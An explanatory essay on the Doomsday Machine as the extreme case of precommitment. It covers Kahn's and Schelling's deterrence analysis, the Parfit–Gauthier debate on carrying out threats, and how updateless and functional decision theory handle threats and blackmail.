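# The Doomsday Machine as a model of precommitment in decision theory and AI agents

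## How the Doomsday Machine makes a threat credible

The Doomsday Machine is an imaginary weapon that automatically destroys all human life once it detects a nuclear attack on its owner's country. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation (a research institute that worked for the US Air Force), described it in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Stanley Kubrick put such a machine into his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's former colleague, writes in a book extract published by WTTW that Kubrick took the name and the concept from Kahn.

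Game theorists and philosophers use the Doomsday Machine as the extreme case of precommitment, which means removing or penalising one's own later options so that others will expect a certain act. Most precommitments can be reversed if one accepts a penalty, but the machine's cannot, so it is a clear test of the counterintuitive claim that someone can do better by having fewer choices. The claim matters for AI agents as well as governments, because it may be easier for a program than for a government to bind itself and prove that it has.

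### Kahn's device and his case against it

*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) reprints the original passage, in which Kahn asks the reader to assume that $10 billion would buy a device whose only function is to kill everyone. Its builders bury it, perhaps thousands of feet down, where an enemy can't reach it. They connect it to a computer, and the computer to hundreds of sensors all over the United States. They program the computer to set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country. The computer does this without a human order, and nobody can stop it.

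Kahn built this example to reject it. In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), he explains that he discussed it at length partly to "highlight and satirize some current notions". His main target was the extreme form of finite deterrence, the view that a country needs only the power to devastate whoever attacks it.

In his satire, Kahn says a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable, and he expects the machine to beat any weapon then in service or planned on the first five counts. Nothing could be more frightening. It is inexorable because the signal that sets it off travels faster than the shock wave that might wreck it, and because it is triggered by a computer rather than a person who might lose their nerve. Even a simple-minded enemy could understand what it does, and its $10 billion cost was small compared with existing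 weapons budgets. Because so simple a system has few places where things can go wrong, Kahn thinks a misfire is less likely than with missile submarines or bombers on airborne alert, though still too likely to accept.

The problem with the Doomsday Machine is that no one can control it. If deterrence breaks down, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", and no one can intervene. Giving a person the trigger wouldn't make the machine acceptable, because no Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the whole world. Kahn thought that most decision makers, if they had to choose, would accept near-surrender or a large risk of surprise attack rather than a Doomsday Machine. In two years of briefings, he found officers and officials almost unanimously opposed to it. The exceptions were some scientists and engineers who, in his view,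 were so focused on making deterrence as effective as possible that they had forgotten everything else.

Judged only on the first five items of the checklist, the machine would be worth buying. Kahn concluded that some of the weapons then available might be unacceptable too, or that people were talking about weapons in the wrong way, and very likely both. He asked how many people it was acceptable to risk, if risking all three billion then alive was out of the question. He guessed that the United States and its allies would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths if deterrence failed, but would refuse a system that risked one or two billion.

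### The deterrence game

Kahn granted that the machine would deter better than anything else. The economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960), helps explain why. To make a threat is to declare that, unless the other party complies, you will do something that would be worse for both of you. A warning only tells the other party what you would want to do anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning; telling him that you will shoot him is, for most people, a threat.

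A warning only has to be understood, but a threat must also be credible, meaning that the other party has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. Credibility is hard to achieve because once the other party has refused to comply, the threatener no longer has any reason to go ahead. A small game with illustrative payoffs shows the problem.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
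| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 5 | −10 |
| Attack, retaliation | −100 | −100 |

The attacker moves first. If it attacks, the defender then decides whether to retaliate. Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working back to the first, assuming that each player will do what is best for them at each point. The defender moves last. Once attacked, it gets −10 if it stops and −100 if it retaliates, so it will not retaliate. The attacker can predict this, so it compares 5 for attacking with 0 for not attacking, and attacks. The result is the same even if the defender has promised to retaliate and owns thousands of missiles.

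Now let the defender install a Doomsday Machine before play begins. Its last move has gone. An attack leads straight to −100 for both sides, the attacker compares that with 0, and no attack comes. The defender ends up ten points better off because it has lost an option that it would certainly have used. (Whether a defender who still had the choice could rationally retaliate is another matter, and the philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier disagree about it. With the machine in place, nobody has to make that decision.)

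Schelling had already described the same manoeuvre in ordinary haggling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows both figures, so he has no reason to believe a buyer who merely insists he won't pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which makes it worse for him than walking away. The seller can see this, so he does best to accept $16,000.

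Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces this line of thought to Schelling's work on foreign aid negotiations, before he joined RAND and applied it to nuclear strategy. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance", for the point at which only one of two parties can still prevent a collision. Without the machine, the defender has the last clear chance to prevent mutual destruction and takes it, but with the machine, the attacker has that chance instead.

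However, Schelling points out that the seller in the house example can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. When someone can undo a commitment, its strength depends on how unwilling they are to do so.

### What the machine needs in order to work

A Doomsday Machine's threat is credible only if the machine is automatic and opponents have more than its owner's word for it. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling retells the story in *The Art of Commitment* and suspects that Khrushchev may not have had any such rockets at the time. Even if he had, an opponent could use backward induction to predict that he would not launch them, as long as the launch still required a person's decision. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*,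 a set of lecture notes on deterrence, therefore requires that any limit on one's own choices be both observable and irreversible.

Even the machine's builders must be unable to stop it. Suppose the defender has a minute after the attack to switch it off before it detonates. The defender then faces the old choice between −10 and −100, and switches it off. Knowing this, the attacker attacks, and the $10 billion has been wasted. The Soviet machine in *Dr. Strangelove* goes off if anyone tampers with it. In *Commitment*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) observes that this trigger is there to guard against the builders' second thoughts, not against the enemy. But it also prevents anyone from safely repairing a faulty sensor.

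This logic also applies to bargaining. In *Fairness and commitment* (2014), Skyrms discusses the same scene alongside the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Normally the proposer has all the power, but the responder would gain it if he could commit in advance to rejecting any offer below a minimum share and let the proposer know.

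The enemy also has to know about the machine. In the film, the Soviet leader has installed it but not yet announced it, which is why Dr. Strangelove ends up shouting about the uselessness of a doomsday machine that nobody has heard of. The game gives a figure for how much the enemy has to believe. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker assigns to there being a working machine, and suppose that without one the defender will not retaliate. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking is then

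5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*,

which falls below zero only when *p* is greater than 5/105, or about 4.8%.

The required probability is low, so a good rumour or a bluff might be enough, and either would deter the attacker without the defender building anything that could misfire. But it is low only because the attacker's gain is so small compared with the catastrophe. If the gain rises from 5 to 50, the required probability rises to one in three. The defender does worst if it builds the machine and hides it perfectly. The attacker, suspecting nothing, attacks, and the defender gets −100 instead of the −10 it would have got with no machine. The nearest real case, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, matched the model only in part. The general staff had to activate it and a small team had to help run it, as Blair (1993) reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. The Soviet military did not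 tell even its own arms negotiators about it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009).

The other side must also learn of the machine before it commits to attacking. Schelling remarks that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the forbidden act before anyone makes the threat. If the attacker has already bound itself to attack, a new machine can't deter it and only guarantees disaster. Those who learn of the machine must also control their own forces. In the film, a rogue American commander orders the attack without the president's authority, so deterring the president would not have been enough to prevent it.

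A machine that deters every deliberate attack could still go off by accident. If the probability of an accident is *q*, the owner's expected payoff is −100*q*. Without the machine, the expected payoff is −10 if the enemy is certain to attack, so the machine improves on that only if *q* is below 10%. The machine must be safer when an attack is less likely. If an undeterred enemy would attack only one time in five, the expected payoff without the machine is −2, and *q* has to be below 2%.

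Even these limits are generous. They apply to the machine's whole working life, and a yearly misfire risk of one in a thousand adds up to nearly 2% over twenty years. They also treat the end of humanity as only ten times as bad as suffering a nuclear attack. If the loss is set at 10,000 instead of 100, the two limits fall to 0.1% and 0.02%. Kahn's conversations suggest that most people prefer caution. Wohlstetter (2010) notes in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's work, that Kahn asked people to choose between an invulnerable system with a 1% risk of accidental war and one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most chose the second, even though a 1% risk is within both of the original limits.

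Better engineering can only partly solve this problem. Slantchev argues that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack early will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a satellite falling out of orbit. A human judge would catch many of those errors but could also decide not to retaliate, which is the option the machine was supposed to remove. Adding a human judge therefore increases control but makes the threat less credible.

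Kahn's trigger avoids part of the difficulty because it waits for actual explosions, but an enemy could still set off four bombs without triggering it. Widening the trigger makes things worse. Kahn imagined a second model, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, which would enforce a published "Soviet Criminal Code" listing every act that the Soviet Union must not commit. He thought the Soviets would probably build a rival machine with incompatible rules. He also thought it impossible to write the list without ambiguities, and the first disagreement about what it meant would end the world.

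### Threats that leave something to chance

In Schelling's alternative to the Doomsday Machine, the threatener still gives up some control, but the threat is no longer certain to be carried out. A threatener who says they *may* carry out a threat is usually in a weak position, because they are admitting that they still have a choice, and everyone knows they would choose not to. But Schelling saw that "may" can be perfectly believable if the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands.

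Schelling gives the example of a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He never has to choose to crash, because at that speed the car might crash anyway. The threat depends on there being speeds at which a crash is possible but not certain. If the car were completely safe below sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the threat would be worthless, because the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never choose to reach sixty.

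Limited wars and military alerts between nuclear powers raise the risk of all-out war, because each escalation makes it more likely that someone will panic, misread a radar screen or misjudge the other side. Schelling pictured American troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off all-out war, so that the danger would grow as the enemy crossed one after another. Others had described the troops as a single trip wire that would set it off.

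In the deterrence game, a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war is just enough to deter an attack, which is then worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25 to the attacker. If the attack comes anyway, because the defender misjudged the enemy or the enemy couldn't restrain an ally, the defender's expected payoff is −14.5, compared with −100 under the Doomsday Machine. The weaker threat can also reduce the risk of accidents. Schelling considers cases in which the risk that a threat goes off by mistake rises in proportion to its firmness, as with a watchdog that is more likely to bite passers-by the readier it is to bite burglars. In such cases, a threat one-twentieth as certain as the machine's is one-twentieth as likely to go off by mistake.

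This is still dangerous. The driver has to speed up before the hitchhiker has any reason to believe him, so both run some risk even if the hitchhiker gives in at once. A government likewise has to do something that leaves everyone, itself included, less sure of keeping events under control. It can't just announce that its readiness for all-out war has risen from 2% yesterday to 7% today. How far it must go depends on what the enemy stands to gain. If the prize were 50 instead of 5, a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war would no longer deter the attacker, and the defender would have to let the risk rise above one in three.

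## Parfit and Gauthier on carrying out threats

Once a Doomsday Machine is in place, its owner has no more decisions to make, so only the decision to install it can be judged wise or foolish. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, imagines an exoskeleton that its wearer can't take off and that forces the wearer's finger onto the retaliation button after an attack. Even though a person's finger presses the button, he argues, this is not an action, because the wearer doesn't do it voluntarily. Only the decision to put the exoskeleton on has to be rational.

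Now suppose that there is no exoskeleton, and a leader deters attack by becoming someone who really would retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, she presses the button on purpose, knowing that it will only make things worse. It may have been rational to become such a person, but Derek Parfit argued that this does not make it rational to press the button. David Gauthier argued for years that it does, and then changed his mind about most threats.

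### Rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) starts from the Self-interest Theory, the view that an act is rational if the agent can expect it to make their own life go best. He asks whether someone who accepts this theory could have good reason to make themselves irrational, and answers with the example of a robbery.

A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting his children, one by one, unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold within five minutes. The police can't arrive for fifteen minutes. If the man opens the safe, the robber will have a reason to kill the whole family, because they could describe the getaway car. If he refuses, the robber may well kill one child to show that he means it. The man has a drug that makes whoever takes it crazy for a short time. He drinks it and is soon reeling about the room, begging the robber to kill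 his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. The robber can get nothing out of him and has less reason to fear him as a witness, so the robber's only option is to run.

Parfit says that taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He uses the term "rational irrationality" for acting irrationally because of a disposition or belief that it was rational to acquire. The man would be wrong to sober up while the robber is in the house, but begging for torture is still not sensible.

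Parfit's argument about threats uses transparent agents, people whose dispositions others can reliably see. (He suggests that cheap and accurate lie detectors might make us all transparent.) Suppose everyone is transparent and nobody ever does what they believe will be worse for them. Nobody can then make a credible threat, because everybody can see that the threatener would back down. Any one of them would therefore benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, even at a loss. The others would see the change and believe his threats, so their best option would be to give in. He might use this power only to protect himself, but he could also demand the largest share of whatever the group produces together, or enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone, himself included.

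The defence against a threat-fulfiller is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, even at a loss. A threat-fulfiller is self-interested except in carrying out his threats, so he makes a threat only when he expects to gain from it. If he can see that his victim will ignore it, he expects to have to carry it out at a cost to himself, so he does not make the threat.

In the case Parfit calls "My Slavery", two transparent people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow up the island. By regularly threatening to use it, he forces the other to work for him, and the only limit on his demands is that he must leave his slave a life worth living. The slave would gain nothing by killing him, because the bomb explodes unless the owner regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. This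 works only because the owner has not already threatened to ignore any such change. The owner might still make a threat, but the risk is small, and the slave's life is so wretched that the risk is worth taking.

In the unlucky sequel, "How I End My Slavery", the owner briefly forgets that his former slave is now a threat-ignorer. He sees the former slave holding a coconut and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets it. The former slave refuses, and the owner, a threat-fulfiller, carries out his threat, killing them both.

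Parfit thinks the refusal was irrational, because the man knew it would be disastrous for him and better for no one. The same reasoning implies that it is irrational for the owner to set off the bomb. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that an act is rational if it is rational to make oneself believe that it is.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about the coconut case. Suppose nobody can become a threat-ignorer without believing it is always rational to ignore threats. Someone who accepts the Self-interest Theory then has good reason to acquire that belief, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. But this is no evidence that the belief is true. The belief is incompatible with the Self-interest Theory, so it is false if the theory is true. If the theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe.

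### Gauthier's case for retaliating

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, borrows a story from David Hume to show what is wrong with judging acts one at a time. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week after that. Both would do better if they helped each other than if they harvested alone. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. If he judges each act only by what it will bring him from then on, he won't return it. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so they both harvest alone.

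Nothing prevented the first farmer from returning the help. Gauthier thinks rationality is a matter of choosing well among the things one can do, not a limit on what one can do. If people who always choose "rationally" can predict that they will do worse by their own standards, he thinks that account of rationality is wrong. He proposed judging a disposition by all the effects of having it, including what other people do because they can see it. On his view, an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition, even if the act itself leaves the person worse off.

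In the 1980s Gauthier applied this to nuclear deterrence. He argued that if sincerely intending to retaliate gives a country its best chance of avoiding attack, it is rational to form that intention, and to retaliate if the attack comes anyway, even though retaliation by then helps nobody. The leader can still justify retaliating on the grounds that she could not have had the protection without being willing to retaliate, and that the odds justified the policy when she adopted it. Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept the policy and reject the act it requires.

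David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sees no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts. The first can be right and the second wrong, even if the first causes the second. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that the intention deters the enemy, while the retaliation does nothing to make the policy succeed and is only an unwelcome side effect of having the intention.

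Parfit then looks for a version of Gauthier's view that can withstand the coconut case. Version (A), Gauthier's original, is that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that this would make one's life go better. The threat-ignorer had that belief, so (A) implies that he was rational to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this.

He later moved to (B), which requires that one *still* has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better. The threat-ignorer loses that reason when the owner makes his fatal threat, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit then changes the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying an order that would have killed him. Acquiring the disposition has therefore made his life go better on the whole, even if it kills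 him now. In this version, a rescue party has also just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. (B) still implies that it is rational for him to refuse. Parfit can see why someone might feel bound by a promise that had served them well, but not why anyone should die out of loyalty to a disposition to ignore threats.

To repair Gauthier's view, Parfit offers version (C), on which it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now. This gives the right answer in the island case. But (C) undermines Gauthier's main aim, which was to show that it is rational to keep promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, someone who could break it quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to do so.

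(C) also gives the wrong answer in the robbery. Gauthier said that the drugged man's crazy acts were rational because they convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts are no longer needed to convince him. The man still beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and none of this does any good. Yet these acts come from a state that is protecting him at that moment, so by (C) they are rational.

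Gauthier replied that intuitions about such cases don't settle much, because he and Parfit were both using "rationality" as a technical term. Parfit denied this. He was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense, and he pointed out that since Gauthier wanted to correct ordinary ideas about rationality, he could not also claim to be using the word in a different sense.

I think that's right as far as the coconut goes.

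It does not solve the farmer's problem, though. On Parfit's view, the farmer should make himself trustworthy, but he has to do so while believing that keeping his word will be irrational.

### Intending what one has no reason to do

The philosopher Gregory Kavka doubted that anyone rational could manage this by simply deciding to. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a country that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely work, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that it is right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. (His argument doesn't stretch to a true Doomsday Machine, which would do far more harm than the attack it is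 meant to prevent.)

He then argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate. She isn't good if she doesn't treat the moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and she isn't rational if she treats them as conclusive but is disposed to retaliate anyway. She can pledge to retaliate, but this is only trying to intend it. People normally intend to do something because they see reasons for doing it, and all her reasons are for having the intention, not for retaliating.

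Kavka expected real cases to be rare, because bluffing usually has some chance of working. Lewis went further and called the paradox "completely bogus" as an account of American nuclear policy.

The toxin puzzle, which Kavka published in 1983 and Gauthier retells, raises the same difficulty without involving war. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He pays for the intention alone, so by morning you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink.

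Gauthier argues that you should drink the toxin. Suppose you could have yourself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If that would convince the scholar, it would be worth a bad night and a day's illness. Gauthier says it is surely better still to decide to drink and avoid the bad night. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

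But the couch works like a small Doomsday Machine, because someone strapped to it doesn't decide anything at eight o'clock. The example therefore shows that the commitment is worth having, but not whether an untied person has any reason to drink. Parfit could agree that it is better to be the sort of person who would. Gauthier does show that people who share his view have a practical advantage, since they can simply decide to drink, while others may need a couch, a drug or a hypnotist. Parfit grants that this may be so, but doubts that people could talk themselves into Gauthier's view just because it would benefit them. The benefit also wouldn't make the view true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only acts by men called Bertie in pink bow ties are rational, the belief would be useful but still false.

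### Gauthier gives up most threats

By 1994 Gauthier had a new test, which Parfit's reply did not take into account. Under this test, carrying out a commitment is rational only if one still expects to do better by doing so than if one had never made any commitment. The farmer's commitment passes because he does better by getting help and returning it than by working alone. The toxin drinker's commitment passes too, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

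Threats normally fail because carrying them out leaves the agent worse off than if she had never made them. In the deterrence game, a defender who retaliates gets −100, while one who had never made a threat would have got −10. Retaliating is therefore irrational, and since a rational agent can't sincerely intend to do something she expects to be irrational, she can't sincerely make the threat either. Gauthier admitted that this was somewhat embarrassing, as he had defended deterrence more than once.

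The test also rules out some useful promises. Gauthier gives an example in which returning a neighbour's help is worth 8 to you with a probability of 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while getting no help is worth 5. Promising to return the help whatever happens has an expected value of 6.4, which is better than 5. Your neighbour would accept this promise, because he gets 10 if you are sure to return the help and 9 if he never helps you. But if you are unlucky, keeping your word leaves you with 0 instead of 5, and under the new test you should break it. You can therefore sincerely promise only to return the help if you are lucky. Your neighbour refuses, because that promise is worth only 8 to him.

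Gauthier softened this result by allowing people to judge a policy as a whole. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy, so it is rational to retaliate. He excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. In the deterrence game, a defender who retaliates once is better off than with no policy only if the policy had already prevented more than nine attacks, each a loss of 10. If the end of humanity counts as −10,000, the policy would have to have prevented about a thousand.

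MacIntosh objects that this protects people from an unlikely disaster by exposing them to one that is certain. In the deterrence game, making a sincere threat that would fail one time in a hundred has an expected loss of 1, while an undeterred attack brings a loss of 10. He also thinks that neither of Gauthier's theories makes commitments binding, because once an intention has had its effect on the other party, the reasoning that favoured forming it favours dropping it. The other party can foresee this, so the intention has no effect.

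His most serious charge is that the 1994 theory is incoherent. A leader who can't sincerely intend to retaliate could still hire someone to brainwash her into it. The theory implies that she should, because her life would probably go better, but also that she shouldn't, because she would end up with an intention it counts as irrational. MacIntosh thinks that the ordinary theory has the same problem, but Parfit can answer that she should hire the brainwasher and will be irrational afterwards, like the man who took the drug. Gauthier can't easily give this answer, because he wanted a theory on which rational people never need to make themselves irrational.

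In MacIntosh's own solution, the leader changes her desires before making the threat, so that she prefers to retaliate against anyone who attacks in spite of it. The change serves her old desires because it makes an attack less likely. Retaliating would serve her new ones, so she never acts against the desires she has at the time. He thinks a fully rational person's desires would change like this automatically, just as beliefs change with new evidence.

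Lewis had already considered a similar case, in which someone implants a desire in herself that doesn't fit with the rest of what she wants. He argued that acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies that one desire without serving her desires as a whole. MacIntosh would have her revise the old desires so that they no longer conflict with the new one. Retaliating is still the worst thing she could do by her original desires, and MacIntosh accepts this as the risk she took to make an attack less likely.

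## Making and resisting threats in updateless and functional decision theory

Parfit and Gauthier disagreed about whether a leader who adopted a policy of retaliation has any reason to follow it after an attack. Two newer theories, developed mostly outside universities, imply that she often does. Both rival causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent should choose the act it expects to have the best effects. A CDT agent treats everything that has already happened as fixed, including other people's predictions of its choice, so it never retaliates in the deterrence game.

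In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. Dai treats the world as a larger program that may call the algorithm in several places, such as when the AI acts and when somebody simulates the AI to predict it. The algorithm should return whatever output produces the best run of the larger program. It doesn't first discard the possibilities that its input rules out, so the idea was later named updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation.

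One of Dai's examples is a coin toss. On heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so a UDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses, although before the toss it would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an AI with this kind of inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

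Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach similar results with a different argument. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, an agent's choice will match the prediction of anyone who accurately models how it decides. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should therefore choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever something runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents don't need costly precommitment devices, because they "always act as they would have precommitted to act".

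### Retaliation without a machine

In the deterrence game, suppose that attackers can predict the defender's policy and that all of them will attack a defender who never retaliates. Suppose also that a fraction *r* will attack whatever they predict, perhaps out of hatred or because they have lost control of their own forces. Never retaliating gives the defender −10. Always retaliating gives her −100*r*, which is better as long as *r* is below 10%. In that case, an updateless defender adopts the policy of retaliating. If an attack comes, she retaliates even though she knows that she has met one of the few attackers she couldn't deter, and that retaliating will now lower her payoff by 90 points with no benefit.

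A UDT defender who would retaliate can deter attacks as a Doomsday Machine does, without sensors or buried bombs, but her enemy must be able to read her policy. An attacker who merely suspects that defenders in general retaliate may well stay away, but he would also stay away from a defender who was bluffing. Her willingness to retaliate then gains her nothing, so under UDT she should not retaliate.

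### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to the victim's side of a dilemma they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She writes a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can't stop the program herself, so it is a small-scale Doomsday Machine. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and the program then sends the victim a letter.

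A CDT agent that receives the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she predicted this. An FDT agent refuses, because it compares what follows from each output of its decision procedure. The blackmailer predicts that output perfectly, so the agent loses $1,000 if the output is "pay", but she never starts the program if it is "refuse".

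Real blackmailers make mistakes. Suppose she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while paying always costs $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the blackmailer has guessed wrong and that it is about to lose $1,000,000. The break-even error rate is one in 1,000, and above that the agent should pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which it should pay, but refusing would then cost only $110. The figure is presumably a slip for 0.11%, which makes the cost $1,100.)

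With a 0.09% error rate, the blackmailer earns $1,000 from every payer she considers and loses an average of $900 on every refuser. She therefore does better to give up blackmail once refusers make up more than about 53% of her potential victims.

### When the same theories recommend threats

Under either theory, a blackmailer can have this advantage too. If everyone she might meet is a CDT agent, the policy "demand $1,000 and publish if they refuse" looks excellent beforehand, because they will all pay. A blackmailer who follows FDT doesn't need the program. She can make the threat in person, and anyone who understands how she decides will believe her. She is what Parfit called a threat-fulfiller, and her policy is profitable as long as she collects more than 1,000 payments for each refusal.

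The same reasoning applies on a larger scale to a country that has the only nuclear weapons and threatens to bomb any other country that tries to build them. If every rival would give in, the policy preserves the monopoly without any bombing, so an updateless government might adopt it. But if a rival has an equally firm policy of building the weapons regardless, the monopolist has to carry out the threat, and both lose. Each government's best policy depends on what it expects the other's to be, and each would prefer that the other adapt. Neither UDT nor FDT, as their inventors have stated them, determines which government should adapt.

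### Threateners that don't respond

Refusing protects a victim only if the threatener's decision depends on what the victim would do. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, because the boulder's path doesn't depend on how the driver would respond, and UDT and FDT agents do swerve. They will also give in to a threatener who ignores how victims would respond, which gives threateners an incentive to be as unresponsive as the boulder. A threatener might deliberately avoid thinking about the victim's policy, or send a representative who has no authority to negotiate, much as some companies let customers reach only staff who can't give refunds.

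Mikhail Samin, who has written about how agents of this kind should handle threats, answers that it matters where the boulder came from. A natural boulder is just part of the landscape. If somebody turned themselves into one because they expected others to swerve, that is a threat, and one shouldn't swerve. A Doomsday Machine belongs with the second kind. Once it is running it responds to nothing, but its builder expected the other side to back down, and nobody would build such machines to use against people who never do. (A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is different again. Repossession serves the bank's own interests, so this is a warning in Schelling's sense, and the owner should pay.)

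It is hard to tell the two kinds of threatener apart, and Mechanical Blackmail leaves very little room for error. Suppose one blackmailer in 500 sends her letter to everybody without considering how they will respond, and the rest predict perfectly. A policy of refusing every letter then costs $2,000 on average, twice as much as paying. The larger the damage relative to the demand, the fewer unresponsive threateners it takes to make always refusing the worse policy.

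### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a less drastic response, probabilistic refusal, in which an agent rejects an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable. In his example, the ultimatum game, two players have $10 to divide, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The demander then expects just under 6 × 5/6 = $5, so asking for $5 would have been better. The responder expects about 4 × 5/6 = $3.33.

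| Demand | Chance of accepting (just under) | Demander expects (just under) | Responder expects (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

A responder who rejected every unfair offer would also remove the incentive to make one, but each rejection would cost the pair the whole $10. With probabilistic refusal, a demand for $6 costs them $1.67 on average. This matters because the demander may honestly believe that $6 is fair, and in that case the two of them will still reach a deal about five times in six. Yudkowsky doesn't regard the occasional rejection as retaliation. The responder isn't trying to hurt the demander, only to make sure that nobody gains by exaggerating what they are owed. (Yudkowsky would have the responder shave off slightly more as demands grow, so that larger ones do worse.)

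The rule also makes it less important to know what kind of threatener one is facing. A demander who commits to asking for $6 whatever the other player does still expects less than $5, so he gains nothing from the commitment.

Samin extends the idea to other games. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. If one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −100. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2, and Samin takes this as the fair outcome. If one driver instead commits to going straight, Samin advises the other to swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss. The other driver expects −3.97, which is worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving but far better than the −100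 he would get by never swerving.

In the deterrence game, the same method leads back to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, with retaliation one time in twenty. The defender then loses an average of 14.5 per attack, and this policy beats never retaliating unless more than about 69% of attackers would attack regardless. Certain retaliation does worse than never retaliating once that share passes 10%. An updateless defender who can randomise and knows what the attacker stands to gain therefore has no reason to imitate Kahn's machine.

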